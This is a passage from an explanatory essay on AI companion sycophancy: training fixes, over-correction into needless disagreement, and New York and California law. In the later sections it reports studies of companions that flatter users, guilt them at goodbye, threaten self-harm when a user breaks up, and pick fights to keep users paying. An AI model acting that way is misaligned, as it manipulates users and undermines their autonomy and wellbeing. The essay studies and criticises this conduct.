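Rewriting the user's statement as a question worked better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. But each conversation was a single message written by a model, and half of all replies scored 1 or less out of 15. General claims about couples are also easier to rewrite than a family quarrel. "She's being dramatic" becomes "Is the sister being dramatic?", which no longer assumes the answer but leaves out the user's exhaustion. Dubois and colleagues warn that the method could make replies seem less empathetic, encourage evasive answers or change what the user meant.

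A developer could turn the instruction to restate a user's message as a neutral question into a training signal. The model would answer the neutral question, and the developer would then reward it for reaching the same judgement when it sees the original message. A separate score for understanding could encourage the model to acknowledge the user's feelings, which the neutral question leaves out.

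A developer could also reward a chatbot for asking real questions, such as "Did you tell her you weren't coming?" The developer could write two disputes that begin with the same message. In one, the user warned her sister a week ahead, and in the other she didn't turn up. A chatbot that asks what happened can advise both users well, while one that guesses will probably fail one of them. None of these studies tested such a reward. It would need a limit on the number of questions, because a chatbot could keep asking to avoid giving an opinion. It should also give no credit for leading questions such as "Has she always been this sensitive?"

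### When a model learns to disagree with everyone

If developers rewarded a chatbot for disagreeing in order to stop flattery, it could earn the reward by finding fault with users who had done nothing wrong. For example, it could tell a user recovering from surgery that she should have made more effort, which would show as little care for her welfare as flattering her.

Experiments on factual questions show that models trained against sycophancy can reject valid information from users. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) examined 1,000 cases in which a model first gave a wrong answer and the user then offered valid information. Models fine-tuned on ordinary anti-sycophancy examples accepted that information only 27% to 47% of the time. The paper's own method, which trains models to reason more carefully about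 what the user has said, raised acceptance to between 65% and 80%.

Instructions can also make models too doubtful. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) added an anti-sycophancy instruction to questions in which the user had stated a false belief. With reasoning turned off, about a fifth of the answers that DeepSeek and Doubao had previously got right became uncertain. In some settings the instruction also reduced wrong answers, by up to 6.5 percentage points. In relationship advice, excessive doubt might look like the hedging reply about the birthday dinner.

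Balanced training examples can help. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) trained models on equal numbers of cases in which the user was right and wrong. The preferred reply agreed with users who were right and corrected those who were wrong, so that the models wouldn't learn to always disagree. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* describes the opposite problem, in which a model trained only to confirm users' correct answers to arithmetic problems also learns to confirm wrong answers.

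Even a balanced set may not be enough, because a good adviser has to change its mind for the right reasons. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) tested whether models could resist unsupported pressure and still accept new evidence. Methods that improved one often made the other worse, and the two behaviours relied on overlapping parts of the models. If the user who missed the dinner objects, "You're just taking her side," she gives the chatbot no new reason to change its answer, but she does give it one if she says, "I'd just had surgery, and I told her last week." A grader that rewards a model for keeping its position when challenged has to tell these objections apart.

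Some proposals limit agreement without rewarding disagreement. Shapira and colleagues would change preference training so that a model's tendency to agree can't rise above its starting level, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce. This wouldn't correct a model that agreed too much to begin with.

*AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users* (2026) proposes a penalty for replies whose emotional tone is too similar to the user's. The penalty stops once the similarity falls below a threshold, so it doesn't reward hostility. But emotional similarity is a poor measure of endorsement. "That sounds exhausting" could be penalized for matching a tired user's mood, while a cheerful "You did absolutely nothing wrong!" could go unpenalized.

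## When should a companion disagree, and who decides?

Someone has to decide when a companion should disagree before anyone can train it to do so. Developers make most of that decision, and users make some of it through their instructions. In October 2026, New York's legislators took over part of it for children. All three groups face disputes that better training can't settle.

### Judging from one side of the story

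The model has only the user's account of skipping her sister's birthday dinner. Telling her she was wrong may therefore be unfair, but the model has no more evidence for telling her she was right. Cheng and colleagues note in their preprint that people often ask about a quarrel because they want an outside view. Unwarranted approval then looks like independent confirmation, although it is based entirely on the user's own account.

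The two mistakes aren't quite equally likely. People tend to tell stories that favour themselves, so a story that makes the teller look bad is more informative than one that makes them look good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the people who describe a quarrel were at fault. Nine in ten of those who weren't at fault describe it in a way that makes them look blameless, and so do six in ten of those who were. After such an account, the chance that the teller was at fault falls only from 50% to 40%. After an account that makes the teller look at fault, it rises to 80%. A model is therefore more likely to be right when it disagrees because of what the user has admitted than when it agrees because of what she has claimed.

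This fails for people who blame themselves too readily. A woman might write, "He was right to be angry, I'd left my phone upstairs." Her account makes her look bad, but it is better evidence of a controlling partner than of her own carelessness. A user who is frightened of someone needs help staying safe rather than a fair summary of that person's point of view.

Models can also overreach when they criticise. The Decoder shows a conversation from Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment about a user leaving a sibling out of an invitation. The non-sycophantic model called this unjustified and pressed the user to consider the sibling's perspective. It was fair to raise the sibling's perspective, but one person's account was not enough to support the verdict. Such verdicts can also be unstable. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* mentions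 research in which changing the pronouns, tone and other cues in forum disputes could reverse a model's advice.

A model can avoid both mistakes by judging only what the user's account supports and asking about the rest. It could say: "I can see why you were too tired to go. I can't tell from this whether she's being dramatic. Did she know you weren't coming?" It has to state the doubt because people often take a neutral reply as approval.

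### Comfort now, disagreement later

At one in the morning, a man whose wife left him hours earlier tells his companion AI that he never did anything wrong. Few friends would choose that moment to go through his faults. Bernard Rimé argued in a 2009 review that people who have just had an upsetting experience first want comfort and contact, and become more willing to rethink it later. The delay may not need to be long, since in his experiment with Frédéric Nils, reframing helped people who had just watched a distressing film, though a film is much milder than a separation.

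A companion that postpones disagreement may never get to voice it, because the man may feel better, close the app and not raise the subject again. If the companion has meanwhile told him that he did nothing wrong, it would have to contradict itself to disagree the next day, and he would have reason to doubt both statements. Comfort that takes no side, such as "This must be a horrible night," is safer because the companion would not have to retract it to disagree later.

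How long a companion can wait to disagree depends on what the user is about to do. If the man plans to sleep, the companion can wait until morning to raise his share of the blame. If he is about to send his wife a furious message, the companion should object at once. It can say "Don't send it tonight" without judging the marriage, and he can accept that while still believing that he was wronged.

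A companion that remembers the conversation could return to the subject the next day. Without memory, it would have to say something before the user leaves, but it shouldn't keep him talking to fit the disagreement in. One honest sentence at the end, such as "When you've slept, it may be worth asking what she'd say about this," takes little of his time, and he can ignore it.

New York law already sets the first response to a user who mentions suicide. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, published by Public.law, requires a companion's operator to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm in users of any age and to refer those users to crisis services.

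### Directness in different cultures

People also disagree about what support should sound like. In an experiment Shelley Taylor and colleagues reported in 2007, some participants wrote a letter asking someone close to them for support before a stressful task, while others only thought about a group they belonged to. European Americans coped better after asking for support, but Asian Americans coped better after only thinking about their group, perhaps because asking made them worry about burdening others. A companion that keeps inviting people to say how they feel may therefore suit some users much better than others.

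Norms of disagreement vary across cultures too. In *Talking Straight* (1986), Tamar Katriel described *dugri* speech, an Israeli style in which blunt disagreement can be a sign of respect. Some of the most encouraging experiments on listeners who disagree involved Israeli students, so those listeners might have scored lower in another culture. In some places, a speaker may say "that could be a little difficult" and expect everyone to understand it as a no. The ELEPHANT test counts indirectness as a form of social sycophancy, but an indirect reply can express disagreement that its intended reader understands.

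Cultural differences justify changing a model's wording, but not letting it agree more with users from some countries. If a model tells an English speaker that her sister had reason to be hurt, it should reach the same conclusion when she describes the same evening in Japanese, even if it phrases it more gently. A model that guessed a user's culture from her name would often be wrong, since people within a country differ a great deal. Asking her how frank she would like it to be is more reliable.

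Some differences do affect the conclusion. A missed birthday dinner is a small lapse in some families and an insult remembered for years in others. If the user wants to make up with her sister, her family's view of birthdays matters more than the view of strangers on an English-language forum.

### Whether adults may choose flattery

An adult may know that a companion will always take her side and still want it. Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, writes about people who love the constant praise she finds annoying. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had dated AI companions, nearly all aged 18 to 25. One autistic participant had a companion that claimed to be autistic too and to have had similar trouble with its family. He said it helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. Adults are free to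 choose friends who flatter them, and a company that overrules such users replaces their idea of a good life with its own.

One reply is that people can't knowingly choose flattery if they can't recognise it. According to Stanford University, participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues apparently could not tell when a model was being too agreeable. Warning labels didn't make flattery noticeably less persuasive. A user may think she has chosen a kind companion with sound judgement when it would have approved of almost anything.

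The second reply is that a companion can also affect people who had no say in how it behaves. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study said that when she described a problem with her boyfriend, her companion would tell her that she was right and he was wrong. Chen and Hiniker also cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with people.

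The psychologist Anat Perry adds a third reply in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary in *Science* on the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Social friction is the discomfort of dealing with people who see things differently, such as a friend who thinks you should apologise. Perry accepts that it doesn't feel good but argues that people need it. Myra Cheng similarly told Stanford that AI makes friction easy to avoid, and warned that people may lose the ability to handle uncomfortable situations. Perry doubts that companies will fix this unprompted. In a passage quoted by Neuroscience News, she writes that longer-term personal development does "not naturally align with engagement-driven metrics".

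Perry's argument about the value of friction better supports sending users back to other people than making chatbots argue with them. Friction with a sister teaches someone about that sister, and the two of them have to find a way to get on afterwards. When a chatbot objects, the user doesn't have to learn about another person or find a way to get on with them. The argument about third parties is also limited, because human friends take sides too, and the effects on relationships that experiments have measured so far are small. However, unlike a flattering friend, one company's default can affect millions of quarrels at once.

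Much of the dispute goes away if users can choose a companion's tone and when it gives opinions, but not what those opinions are. An adult can reasonably ask for encouragement, or ask a companion to just listen tonight, and the companion can do both honestly. It is different when a user asks whether she wronged someone and the system would say "you did nothing wrong" whatever had happened. She might not want that answer if she knew how the system had produced it, and the answer also concerns the other person.

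Users could also decide in advance. Someone who knows that she sends angry messages at night could, while calm, tell her companion to object when she tries to send one. She may be annoyed when it does, but the choice was hers and not the company's. This would respect autonomy better than a fixed rule or a thumbs-up given while upset, though it helps only people who know their own habits.

### Companions that resist being left

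The case for free choice also assumes that users can leave. Chen and Hiniker's participants, from seven countries, described companions that made leaving hard. A woman who said goodbye before deleting her app had a farewell conversation so emotional that she began to doubt her decision. Another told her companion she wanted to break up, and it replied that it would kill itself. When a student mentioned he was tired of studying, his companion's reply was about whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved.

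Many of these companions intensified the relationship first, by proposing, flirting or declaring the user the most important person in their life. Some ended nearly every message with a question. They also often agreed with users. When one woman said she gave up easily, her companion told her backing away was "actually a very smart thing to do". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often.

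But the same companions could be very disagreeable. One objected to a user's dress because it would attract attention, and told her that she was overreacting. Another accused a user of being unfaithful because she was sitting next to a male student in a scene they had invented together. One woman's companion would pick a fight and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more. All of this is friction, and a developer who rewarded companions simply for challenging their users could encourage it.

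Whether a companion should disagree depends partly on who benefits. If the user who skipped the dinner rings her sister, they both benefit, and she spends a few minutes less talking to the companion. But if the companion argues that she should stay in and talk to it, only the company benefits. A companion therefore has no good reason to dispute a user's decision to leave it.

The experiences of sixteen people, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, can't show how common any of this is or prove that companies designed it. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a book character with a mental illness, and models trained on fiction will have learned from many stories about jealous lovers. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, provides better evidence on frequency. They examined 1,200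 real goodbyes on popular companion apps and found that about four in ten replies used a manipulative tactic, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In their experiments, such replies made people send up to 14 times as many further messages. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did, so the time people spend with a companion is a poor measure of whether they want to be there.

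In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model classified as probably written by teenagers. The posts described comfort and a place to rehearse difficult conversations, but also dependence and lost time with friends. People who knew their companion was artificial could still feel guilt or grief. Because the researchers searched for signs of attachment and overuse, the posts illustrate what dependence is like but can't be used to estimate how many teenagers experience it. Like Chen and Hiniker, the researchers want companies to make it easier to leave a companion. They also suggest letting users control what a companion remembers and take their data with them.

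### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both reject flattery in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people follow, since it rules out even white lies. Anthropic wants Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and treats a deliberately vague answer given to placate someone as a failure of honesty. The vague reply about the birthday dinner would probably fail that standard.

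The constitution lets Claude comfort people through what it chooses to emphasise. In one example, someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done, but it can say that hindsight makes clear what wasn't clear at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the person cared. This is also a reasonable way to handle the problem of timing, because nothing in the reply would need correcting later.

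The section against sycophancy in OpenAI's Model Spec says that the facts in an answer shouldn't depend on how the user phrases the question, and that the assistant shouldn't change its position just to agree. In practice this is close to Anthropic's standard, though it is easier to apply to a question with a checkable answer than to a quarrel between sisters.

The two companies again take similar positions on dependence. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance for its models to support users' ties to the wider world, including users who think of the assistant as a companion. Neither company forbids warmth or treats a long conversation as a success in itself.

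Microsoft's 37-page draft instead emphasizes keeping humans in control of very capable AI, and will guide models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for the company's future models. Human control doesn't settle how a companion should treat its user, because a model could accept every instruction to stop and still tell each user that they were right.

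A developer's written norms also don't guarantee how its model will behave. Six of Chen and Hiniker's 16 participants had relationships with general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The student whose companion expressed worry that he would stop talking to it was using ChatGPT. The conversation may have happened before OpenAI wrote its section on real-world ties, and he may have asked for a needy character. If he did, the incident shows how easily a user's instructions can lead a model away from its developer's general aims.

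### What the law requires

California and New York have both passed laws on companion chatbots, but only New York's mentions flattery.

| | California, SB 243 | New York, S9051 |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed on 28 October 2026, due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Who it protects | All users, with extra rules for known minors | Minors, and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked |
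| Flattery or sycophancy | No rule | Prohibited, without a definition |
| Honesty about being an AI | Disclosure when a user could be misled, and reminders for minors every three hours | No suggestion that the chatbot is human, alive or has feelings |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that includes referral to crisis services | No content that promotes or facilitates either |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |

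An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to act against features that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed. California went further for children in September 2026. According to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), developers will have to assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit. The new laws also limit chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). An audit could in principle cover flattery, but a session limit affects only how long a child talks to a chatbot.

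New York's law addresses agreement much more directly. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lists 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature, including output that engages in "flattery or sycophancy with the user". The law covers almost any generative chatbot that holds a conversation, apart from narrow tools such as customer-service bots. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that nobody has yet ruled on whether the law covers general-purpose assistants. It also notes that one news report gave a starting date of 1 June. The date in the text of the law is 1 January.

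Suppose the user who skipped the birthday dinner is 16. The flattering reply would probably break the law, and the supportive one might too. The law also prohibits output "framed as" the chatbot's personal opinions, even when the user asks for them, and "I don't think she's being dramatic" sounds like an opinion. The chatbot could avoid this by saying "Being hurt about a missed birthday isn't necessarily dramatic." A second rule restricts unprompted remarks about the user's emotions, so a gentle "I wonder if you feel a bit guilty too" could break it. A third stops the chatbot from using personal matters the user shared in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. It couldn't comfort the user tonight and return to the disagreement tomorrow, or remember that she had told it about her surgery last week.

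These rules have good reasons behind them. Brinsa (2026) reports in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, so that guilt will keep them talking. Limits on memory and emotional appeals make that harder. But a company facing penalties of $25,000 per violation may decide that vague replies to teenagers are safest. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the Associated Press that the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The Business Council objected to an earlier version of the law in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, arguing that broad definitions would cut minors off from useful tools.

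The attorney general can issue regulations, and their effect will depend largely on how they define sycophancy. A definition that counted all validation, as ELEPHANT does, would discourage chatbots from telling an exhausted 16-year-old that her exhaustion makes sense. A definition limited to unwarranted endorsement would allow that, but an enforcer would have to judge what was warranted from the same one-sided story the chatbot had.

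Once a company has checked their age, the law lets adults choose for themselves, including a companion that flatters them as much as they like. An adult who declines the check gets the same restricted chatbot as a child.
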